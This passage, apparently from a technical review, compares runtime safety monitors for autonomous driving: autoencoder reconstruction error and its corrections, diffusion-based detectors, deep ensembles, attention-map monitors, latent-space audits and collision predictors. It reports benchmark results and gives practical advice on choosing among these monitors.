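where θ and φ are the trained weights of the decoder and encoder, and φ̂ are the encoder weights after the adjustment. An ordinary image should gain little, because training has already fitted the encoder to images like it. The decoder has to stay fixed. When they adjusted it as well, the network could learn to rebuild any single image, and the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195.

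A third correction adds a distance between codes. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, suggest that some unfamiliar images lie close to the surface of images the decoder can produce, but far from the part of it where the training images lie. In a linear autoencoder, for instance, an image could lie exactly in the subspace, with an error of zero, yet ten times as far from its centre as any training image. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures this:

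D_M = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

z is the image's code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training codes. The distance is large when a code differs from the mean by many standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the latent variables. Denouden and colleagues divide this distance and the reconstruction error by their standard deviations on ordinary images and add them together.

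They trained autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the training digit, the combined score accepted fewer unfamiliar digits than reconstruction error alone in eight of ten cases. When the training digit was 8, it still accepted 62.5% of unfamiliar digits, down from 99.8%. When the training digit was 5, the share accepted rose from 27% to 66%. The combined score was most useful with larger codes. When the training digit was 0, enlarging the code from 8 to 64 numbers raised the share accepted by reconstruction error alone from 4% to 28%, but the combined score accepted only 2% with 64 numbers.

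Xiao and colleagues compared all three corrections on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs, with the compressed size taken from PNG files.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Mahalanobis distance | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.279 | 0.875 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.527 | 0.691 |
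| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
| A single colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.431 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.983 | 0.994 |

The complexity correction worked well on simple images but made noise look familiar. Noise compresses badly, and the VAE's likelihoods for noise and photographs were much closer together than Glow's, so the compressed size largely determined the score. This could matter at night, when camera images are grainier.

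The Mahalanobis distance helped little with simple images. In the fog example, the code of the foggy image moves towards the code of plain grey. If the grey code lies near the centre of the training codes, the distance shrinks along with the reconstruction error. An AUROC of 0.279 for house numbers fits this pattern.

Likelihood regret never failed outright, but it was weak on scenes and faces. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to textures that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and an unfamiliar road scene will usually share many textures with familiar ones. The method is also slow, taking just under 0.3 seconds for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A camera running at 10 frames a second leaves only 0.1 seconds for each image, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels.

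### Zhou's two conditions

Zhou's *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives two conditions that must hold for reconstruction error to be a valid measure of unfamiliarity. The image's code must fall within the region that the codes of ordinary images occupy, and the decoder must be able to rebuild ordinary images from that region. When both conditions hold, the decoder turns an unfamiliar image's code into something ordinary, which differs from the input. If the code falls outside the region, the decoder may still reconstruct the unfamiliar image well.

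A completely black image is the plainest counterexample. A network without constant terms in its layers turns zeros into zeros, so it rebuilds the image perfectly. Zhou also derives an upper bound on the error of a network with the common ReLU activation function, which is linear within each region of its inputs:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

Γ and B are the matrix and constant vector that describe the network's calculation in the region containing x, and I is the identity matrix. The bound gets smaller as the input values get smaller, so the maximum error it allows is lower for a dark image than for a bright one.

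The two conditions conflict, because a tightly restricted code makes it easier to recognise codes outside the ordinary region but cannot hold all the detail of a large photograph. Zhou therefore reconstructs a classifier's features, the activations just before its final layer, instead of the pixels. Zhou then divides the error by the size of the features, because classifiers tend to produce weaker activations for unfamiliar images. In one test, with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary set and cropped LSUN scenes as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.70 for pixels, 0.075 for features without the division and 0.98 for features with it.

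This monitor is no longer black-box, and the experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels. It worked best when the classifier was trained without weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting. For one classifier, omitting weight decay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%, a large loss for a safety component.

Engineers could apply a similar division to pixels without changing the component. Dividing by the contrast would cancel the fall in error in the fog example, as would the correlation that Pomerleau used in the 1990s. But the foggy image would then score the same as the clear one, so it would still raise no alarm.

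### Diffusion models

A more powerful generative model might seem the natural remedy. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so a monitor can add noise to a camera image, have the model remove it and compare the result with the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that even an ideal model of this kind can rebuild unfamiliar images better than ordinary ones. At a given noise level, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on ordinary ones is

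Δ = (V_q − V_p) + G

V_q and V_p are the smallest average errors that any denoiser could achieve on the unfamiliar and the ordinary images, respectively. G, which is never negative, measures how much the two distributions differ after the noise is added. If the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, the first term outweighs G and the scores are in the wrong order.

Suppose, for example, that the pixels of clear images vary independently around grey, following a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and that the noise added for the denoiser to remove also has a variance of 1. Fog halves the contrast, which reduces the variance of the pixels to 0.25. Then V_p = 0.5, V_q = 0.2 and G = 0.11. The ideal denoiser for clear images has an average error of 0.50 on clear images but only 0.31 on foggy ones. Real pixels are not independent, but training the network better would not remove the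 effect.

Using likelihood instead of reconstruction error does not avoid the problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) shows that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, and proposes another complexity correction.

Javid and colleagues keep the reconstruction error but add a second score. They change the noisy image slightly in many random directions and record how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. They standardise both scores on ordinary images and take a weighted average. To choose the layer without unfamiliar images, they rotate and flip ordinary ones and pick the layer that best separates these from the originals.

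The combined score raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods on a benchmark of 12 pairs of image sets. In one pair, the model learned from photographs of faces and had to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. The method ran more than 30 times faster than EigenScore, the best earlier method on that benchmark. It may still be too slow to finish within the 50 to 100 ms between camera frames, because each random direction requires two more passes through part of the network.

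*Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025) applies diffusion models to anomaly detection for off-road navigation, a task closer to driving. The mathematics already shows that a stronger model alone would not stop reconstruction error from misjudging some scenes. For road cars, the case for replacing the autoencoder still depends on tests in fog, in darkness and on the vehicle's own computer.

### Ordinary scenes that raise false alarms

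A busy but harmless scene can cause the opposite mistake, as with the speed-limit sign that Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder could not reconstruct. Rare scenes are especially prone to this because training minimises the average error. If 99 frames show a straight road and one shows a bend, reducing the error by 0.001 on every straight-road frame lowers the average as much as reducing it by 0.099 on the bend. The network therefore uses most of its limited code for the common scenes.

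A larger code can help. SelfOracle's VAE had a code of only two numbers, which Stocco and Tonella later judged too small in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*. But a larger code also makes unfamiliar images easier to rebuild, so it can worsen the first failure.

Stocco and Tonella's alternative is to retrain the autoencoder with more weight on the ordinary frames it rebuilds badly. While the car drives, their software looks for frames with an error above the threshold on which the car is nevertheless driving well. It counts these as likely false alarms. They tried two ways of judging the driving:

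- **Distance from the centre of the road.** The limit was 0.5 or 1.5 m, depending on the track.
- **Uncertainty of the steering network.** The software runs the network 128 times on the same image with different units randomly switched off, and measures how much the steering angle varies. This requires access to the network's internals.

Retraining then minimises a weighted sum of the errors,

L_w = Σ wᵢ eᵢ

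where the weight wᵢ of each frame depends on its error before retraining. Badly rebuilt frames therefore have more influence on the result. The images need no labels, so the car can collect them during normal use.

In sunny weather on SelfOracle's three simulated tracks, a VAE with a 16-number code produced an average of 149 likely false alarms per track. After retraining, this fell to 3 when the software judged the driving by distance from the centre, and to 11 when it judged by uncertainty. In separate runs with increasing rain, retraining also improved the prediction of crashes and departures from the road. With either way of judging the driving, precision rose from 70% to 90%, recall from 73% to 91% and F1 from 69% to 89%. A VAE with a two-number code benefited much less, presumably because its code was too small to represent the difficult scenes. Its likely false alarms fell from 143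 to between 58 and 72, and its F1 reached only 55% to 58%.

Stocco and Tonella also tried copying the badly rebuilt frames and discarding some of the others. This removed nearly as many false alarms, but it changed the errors more on frames that had previously been rebuilt well. With a two-number code, it caused false alarms on a long run of ordinary frames on one track. Networks often lose earlier abilities when they learn from new data, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

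The gains may be smaller on real roads, because retraining and testing took place on the same tracks and rain was the only unfamiliar condition. Part of the improvement may also come from training longer. Retraining added up to 50 passes through the data, and the results include no autoencoder that received the same extra training with equal weights.

A more serious danger is that the monitor will learn to accept real hazards. Suppose a car drives safely through light rain for several minutes. The software labels the rainy frames as false alarms, and retraining teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct them. If the rain then becomes heavy enough to cause errors in the steering network, the reconstruction error rises later than it would have without retraining. In the car-park demonstration by Aslam and colleagues, retraining caused the monitor to stop raising an alarm for a person lying in the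 car's path.

Stocco and Tonella acknowledge the risk and report that it did not arise in their experiments. But they retrained only on frames from sunny weather, so the autoencoder had no opportunity to learn a hazard. Engineers who use the method should at least inspect the collected frames before retraining, and test each new monitor on a fixed set of hazards that it must still recognise.

### Unusual images that cause no failure

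In Cai and Koutsoukos's painted-line test, the monitor raised alarms in all 105 drives, but there were only 69 crashes, which shows particularly clearly that unusual images do not always lead to failures. The car had to turn right at a corner, and the position and angle of the two painted lines varied from drive to drive. The monitor was trained on 506 images of the simulated roads without such lines, in clear and cloudy weather, and calibrated on another 127.

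The crash depended on how the driving network reacted to the lines, but the monitor responded only to the lines themselves. Cai and Koutsoukos do not determine whether any monitor could tell from the images alone which lines would cause a crash.

Even so, the car crashed in 66% of the drives with an alarm, so slowing down each time would have been sensible. That figure covers only lines designed to cause a crash. Real roads have tar seams, skid marks and shadows that might produce equally high reconstruction error but rarely mislead a driving network. Every drive in the experiment also had lines, so a monitor whose alarm was always on would have achieved the same result.

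Conversely, no monitor of this kind can detect a failure on a familiar image. If a labelling mistake added 20 m to every distance in a distance estimator's training data, the estimator would learn to overestimate distances and the car would brake far too late. The mistake would not affect an autoencoder trained on the same images, because it never uses the labels. The autoencoder would reconstruct the road well and raise no alarm before the crash.

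Differences in training can also leave the autoencoder and the steering network able to handle different conditions. Stocco and Tonella altered 60% of the steering network's training images, for example by flipping them or changing the shadows and brightness, so that it would cope with more conditions. They left the autoencoder's images unaltered because they wanted it to reconstruct such variations badly. The monitor may therefore raise an alarm at a change in brightness that the steering network has learned to handle. If the autoencoder instead copes with a wider range of conditions than the steering network, the monitor will miss real dangers.

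These cases, like the rejected construction worker in SMIRK's tests, support the view of Guérin and colleagues that engineers should judge monitors by the component's errors. The main reply is that engineers can only measure errors in conditions they have tested, and a monitor that learns from known errors may be unreliable in conditions nobody anticipated. Cai and Koutsoukos similarly note that the component's error rate in testing may differ from its true error rate when inputs come from outside the training distribution. If a distance estimator has been tested only in light rain, a correct answer in a storm does not show that the next one will be correct. An alarm signals that the car has left the conditions covered by the tests, which is useful whether or not the current estimate is right.

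This reply is convincing when the car slows down or takes a second sensor reading in response, and when engineers record the images for later testing. It is much weaker when an alarm overrides the component, as in SMIRK, because the car then discards an answer that may be correct. It also does not address errors on familiar images, which require a check on the component's output or internal state.

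## Choosing between reconstruction error and other monitors

An image autoencoder needs only the camera images at run time, but it cannot detect a component's errors on familiar images. Most monitors that can detect such errors also need the component's outputs, its internals or recorded examples of its mistakes.

| Monitor | Needs while driving | Needs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Image autoencoder | Camera images | Ordinary images |
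| Density of pretrained vision features | Camera images | Ordinary images |
| Deep ensemble | Camera images | Ordinary images with correct outputs, such as steering angles |
| Consistency check | The component's outputs | Rules, or a record of normal outputs |
| Attention maps | Camera images and the component's gradients | Ordinary images |
| Dropout | A component that can run with some units switched off | Often a retrained component |
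| Density of internal features | The component's activations | Ordinary images |
| Supervised failure predictor | Any of these signals | Examples of errors |

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, qualify the first row. They prefer to call SelfOracle a "data-box" monitor because its autoencoder learns from the driving network's training images.

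### How the alternatives work

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, turned attention maps, a kind of saliency map, into an alarm score for a steering network. They calculate how much the steering angle f(x) would change if each pixel changed slightly, and average the result over n = 20 copies of the image with random noise added:

h(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂x

On an ordinary road, the driving network's attention concentrates on the edges of the lane. Before a failure, some of it often moves to the background. ThirdEye reduces each attention map to one number in one of three ways: its average intensity, the average change since the previous map, or a VAE's error in reconstructing the map. The third is also a reconstruction error, but it measures how unusual the network's attention is instead of how unusual the scene looks.

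Dropout and deep ensembles measure disagreement. With dropout, the outputs come from one network that runs repeatedly with different units switched off, as in Stocco and Tonella's retraining method. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. In both cases the score is the variance of the outputs:

σ² = (1/N) Σ (yₙ − ȳ)²

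where yₙ is one of the N outputs and ȳ is their average. Suppose five networks choose steering angles of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 degrees. The average is 4 and the variance 0.4. If they choose −6, 0, 4, 9 and 13 degrees, the average is still 4 but the variance is 44. Networks that learned from the same wrong labels may agree on the same wrong answer, so a low variance does not prove that the output is correct.

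Density monitors take a network's internal description z of each training image and fit a probability distribution to all of them. A common choice is a mixture of normal distributions, with the score

s = −log Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of the k-th distribution, and μₖ and Σₖ are its mean and covariance. A high score means that few training images had a similar description.

The monitor is white-box if the features z come from the monitored component, and black-box if they come from a large pretrained vision model, in which case it needs the same inputs as an autoencoder. Pretrained features did best in the benchmark described earlier, but the network that computes them is much larger than a small autoencoder.

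A supervised failure predictor learns from examples of errors, which need not be crashes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, ran a driving model on real recordings, measured how far its predictions differed from what the human driver did, and trained a second model to predict that difference. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) compared two inputs for predicting when a steering network's angle would be more than five degrees from the correct one, and found that the network's saliency maps worked better than the camera images.

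Consistency checks use only outputs. Dario and colleagues list checks for detected objects with implausible positions or proportions, and for objects that appear and vanish from one frame to the next. Each task needs its own rules, written by an expert in that task.

### ThirdEye and SelfOracle

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle's VAE on the DAVE-2 steering network in the Udacity simulator. They used 21 laps in severe weather or darkness from the SelfOracle experiment and 30 new laps in milder weather. Another 20 laps, in sunshine, were driven by *mutants*, versions of DAVE-2 that the researchers deliberately damaged, for example by training them with wrong labels or a poor learning rate. The 71 laps contained 349 failures.

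They scored each monitor by F3, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall much more weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The best versions of ThirdEye averaged 85%, and SelfOracle averaged 57%. On the mutants, ThirdEye warned of nearly every failure and SelfOracle of 74%. In one of these laps, the damaged network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road, because until then the camera showed a familiar track in good weather.

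The comparison is less clear for weather. In severe conditions, the article reports 23% precision and 87% recall for SelfOracle. Those figures give an F3 of about 68%, but the article reports 33%. The difference could come from averaging over very uneven conditions or from a calculation error.

### The 2024 study of uncertainty methods

Grewal and colleagues tested dropout and deep ensembles on the same three groups of laps and compared them with SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They built ensembles of 2 to 120 DAVE-2 networks and tried dropout rates from 5% to 35%. They used each monitor's highest value in a window as its score and set the threshold with a fitted Gamma distribution. They counted an alarm as correct if it came in the window one, two or three seconds before a failure, and averaged the results for the three lead times. The test set contained 265 failures.

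| Monitor | F3, severe weather | F3, mild weather | F3, mutants | Precision, all | Recall, all | F3, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 79 | 96 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 37 | 92 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 24 | 88 | 66 |

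The ensembles did best overall, and their advantage over both earlier monitors was statistically significant. Dropout was not significantly better than SelfOracle by the same test.

In severe weather, however, the autoencoder, SelfOracle, beat the two smaller ensembles. The ensembles caught every failure, but only 42% of their alarms were correct, against 72% for SelfOracle. F3 barely penalises false alarms. By F1, which weights precision and recall equally, SelfOracle would score about 82% and the small ensembles 59%. Severe weather is also what SelfOracle's designers built it for.

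SelfOracle caught 82% of the mutants' failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. A likely reason is that the picture becomes unusual as the car drifts towards the edge of the road, which leaves little time to react.

The two studies rank ThirdEye and SelfOracle in opposite order, although they share the simulator, the steering network and most of the laps. Grewal and colleagues attribute the reversal to their windows, which they based on each recording's actual frame rate instead of a fixed 15 frames. They also picked the best threshold setting for each monitor, which moved SelfOracle from a 5% to a 1% expected false-alarm rate. A ranking that depends on such choices is weak evidence for either monitor. The ensembles' lead is more convincing because they did well at every threshold setting tested.

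Ensembles do not seem to need access to the inside of the driving network, although Grewal and colleagues describe them as white-box monitors. In their experiment, ensembles of newly trained, unmutated networks scored images from recorded laps that the original DAVE-2 or a mutant had steered. These networks could not have detected a mutant's internal damage, so they must have disagreed about the images its driving produced. A carmaker could build such an ensemble without opening the supplier's network, provided it has its own driving images and the matching human steering angles.

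The small ensembles were also fast. On a 16-thread desktop processor, five networks took 2.5 ms per image and fifty took 17.7 ms, compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle and 13.6 ms for 32 dropout runs. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles because it computes an attention map for every image. The fifty networks used 1.37 GB of memory. The reported 27.6 GB for SelfOracle probably reflects the test program more than the autoencoder, since another VAE monitor needed 3.6 GB.

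These computing requirements are low because a DAVE-2 network takes up only 4.7 MB. An ensemble's requirements grow with the size of the driving network, and recent driving networks are far larger. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, has 10 billion parameters, so an ensemble of five would have 50 billion. An autoencoder's requirements do not depend on the size of the component it monitors.

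### Checking a plan against its explanation

Alpamayo produces a short written explanation with each planned path, for example that it intends to change lane because the traffic ahead is slow. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked whether the explanation and the path are consistent. Software first describes the path relative to the lanes on a map, and a language model then compares that description with the explanation.

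The researchers examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths by hand and found a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly because they mentioned things the cameras did not show. In the other 100 pairs, 26 paths contradicted their explanations. Of those 26 paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent paths. The automatic check detected the contradictions with an F1 score between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the language model.

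Yu and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are common and that the check is not a complete safety monitor. The check also requires reliable explanations, which people selected by hand in this test.

### Internal features compared with speed and planned path

White-box monitors are appealing because a component's activations might reveal trouble before its output does. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* tested whether access to activations is worth having, using VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras.

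For VAD, small networks were trained to predict failures from one of three inputs. The first was the planner's internal representation, a list of 512 numbers. The second was a list of 24 numbers: nine for the car's motion, three for the driving command and twelve for the planned path. The third combined both lists. The table gives AUROCs on nuScenes validation frames.

| Failure to predict | Internal features | Motion, command and path | Both |
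|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Average path error over 2 m, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Sideways error over 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading error over 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the internal features never produced a statistically clear improvement, but the choice of comparison mattered a lot. For the second row, motion and command alone reached 0.753, and path and command alone reached 0.815. The internal features would have looked like the best available signal if they had been compared with either of these instead.

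Part of the explanation may be that path error grows with speed. Path error is the distance from the path the human driver took, and most of it lies along the road, not across it. If the planner's estimate of the driver's speed is off by 10%, the average error over three seconds is about 0.9 m at 18 km/h and 2.6 m at 54 km/h, and only the second exceeds the 2 m limit. A monitor with access to the speed can therefore predict many of these "failures" without detecting anything wrong.

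The researchers recognised a related problem, which is that the planned path helps define the error it is used to predict. They therefore added the last two rows of the table, where the labels depend on road users and the map, which the monitor has no access to. All the AUROCs are lower in those rows, but the internal features still have no clear advantage.

LaneSegNet gave a similar result. Failure meant an average error of more than half a metre in the lanes the network had matched to real ones, so lanes it missed altogether did not count. The best density score, which needed no labelled errors, reached 0.729. A trained monitor that used the internal features reached 0.780. One that used only the finished lane map, summarised in 167 numbers, reached 0.825, and one that used both the map and the internal features reached 0.811.

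This is encouraging for black-box monitoring, because a carmaker that can see a component's outputs and the car's motion may lose little without access to the component's activations. The conclusion may not hold everywhere, because the audit covers only two networks and fairly simple monitors, and nobody drove a car with the monitors switched on.

The audit does not show that image autoencoders work, because the researchers did not test one. The successful black-box monitors learned from labelled errors and relied on motion and outputs, which an image autoencoder does not use. The most similar monitor in the audit measured the density of VAD's front-camera features. Its AUROC for the second row of the table was 0.500, which is equal to chance. Density in VAD's overhead view of the scene had an AUROC of 0.526.

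Those two figures show that, on ordinary roads, novelty can be useless for predicting which plans will go wrong. But they are not enough to rule out autoencoders either. The researchers averaged the features over the whole frame, which can hide small objects. The training and test frames also came from the same data set, so there were few new conditions for a novelty score to detect.

### Learning to predict collisions

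*EvoEye* trains a monitor on collisions. The monitor reads the messages passed between the parts of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which describe detected obstacles, their predicted movements, the car's planned path and its control commands. A network with about 25,000 parameters uses the last five sets of messages to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. It runs in 2.5 ms on an ordinary processor.

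Its designers simulated two situations in CARLA: vehicles cutting in on a motorway and a junction without protected turns. They compared the monitor with a simple rule based on time to collision, and with an autoencoder that reconstructs the same messages. They trained the autoencoder only on frames without a collision. The table gives frame-level results before and after six more hours of simulation aimed at the monitor's mistakes, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms.

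| Monitor | Motorway: AUROC | Motorway: recall | Junction: AUROC | Junction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.558 | 0% | 0.857 | 35% |
| Autoencoder on messages | 0.579 | 11% | 0.714 | 23% |
| EvoEye, before | 0.774 | 49% | 0.918 | 65% |
| EvoEye, after | 0.800 | 56% | 0.943 | 75% |

The extra simulations hardly helped the autoencoder. This is a fair test of whether labelled collisions are useful, but it gives no information about reconstructing camera images.

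EvoEye's first version gave a warning in all 25 motorway runs that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 such runs at the junction, with median warning times of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds. But the published precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe motorway runs, which lasted about 22 seconds on average, and in 26 of the 33 safe junction runs. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it raised an alarm in 30 safe motorway runs and 4 safe junction runs, but missed 4 motorway collisions and 35 junction collisions. An alarm this frequent could justify a slightly larger following distance but not an emergency stop.

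### A practical guide

An image autoencoder is a sensible choice when engineers have no examples of failure, have no access to the monitored component, and are mainly worried about changes that affect most of the picture, such as heavy rain or a dirty lens. SelfOracle's result in severe weather supports this use. Because many alarms will be false, the vehicle should respond to them mildly, for example by slowing down or recording the images.

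Even in this situation there are alternatives to the autoencoder. The first to try is the density of pretrained features, which needs the same images and no labels, if the vehicle's computer can run the larger network. A check of brightness and contrast needs almost no computation and may detect the same fog. If the recordings include the driver's steering, engineers can also train a small ensemble of their own. It would measure how hard the scene is for their networks, which may differ from how hard it is for the supplier's.

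Engineers can usually see the outputs of a supplier's closed unit and use them to create the missing labels. They can run the unit on recorded drives and mark the moments when its output differs sharply from what the driver did, as Hecker and colleagues did with their own driving model. After enough driving, the engineers can train a failure predictor on the unit's outputs and the car's motion without seeing the unit's weights. The driver is not always right, so somebody should check a sample of the marked moments.

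Reconstruction error works better as one signal among several when the car needs to detect both unfamiliar conditions and ordinary driving mistakes. In the 2024 study, SelfOracle did well in severe weather and poorly on the mutants, while ThirdEye did the reverse. Grewal and colleagues expect no hybrid to beat their ensembles, but they base this on the computation a hybrid would need and did not test one. Combining monitors can also increase false alarms. If two monitors each raise false alarms on 1% of frames and either can trigger the response, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%.

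The audit's method can help engineers decide whether the autoencoder is worth including. They first train a failure predictor on the car's motion and the component's outputs. They then train a second version with the reconstruction error as an added input and compare the two on the same held-out drives. If the second version is no better on ordinary roads, the test should continue with unfamiliar weather and objects, where the autoencoder might still help.

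Another monitor is the better choice in three common cases:

- **The main risk is error on familiar images.** Hodge and colleagues give the example of a detector that never learns a particular traffic sign because its designers tuned the training for the best overall score. A supervised predictor or a consistency check can address this, and an image autoencoder cannot.
- **The steering network is small and the engineers control its training.** Five or ten copies are then affordable, and the 2024 results favour them clearly over reconstruction error.
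- **The danger lies in how other vehicles move.** Each image of a car cutting in may look normal. Time to collision is a reasonable baseline at junctions, and a monitor trained on simulated collisions can improve on it.

When a monitor's alarm stops a pedestrian recogniser from triggering braking, as in SMIRK, the choice of monitor should depend on how many correct detections each one rejects. None of the comparisons in this section measured that, so engineers would have to repeat them with the recogniser's own errors and with people in many kinds of clothing.
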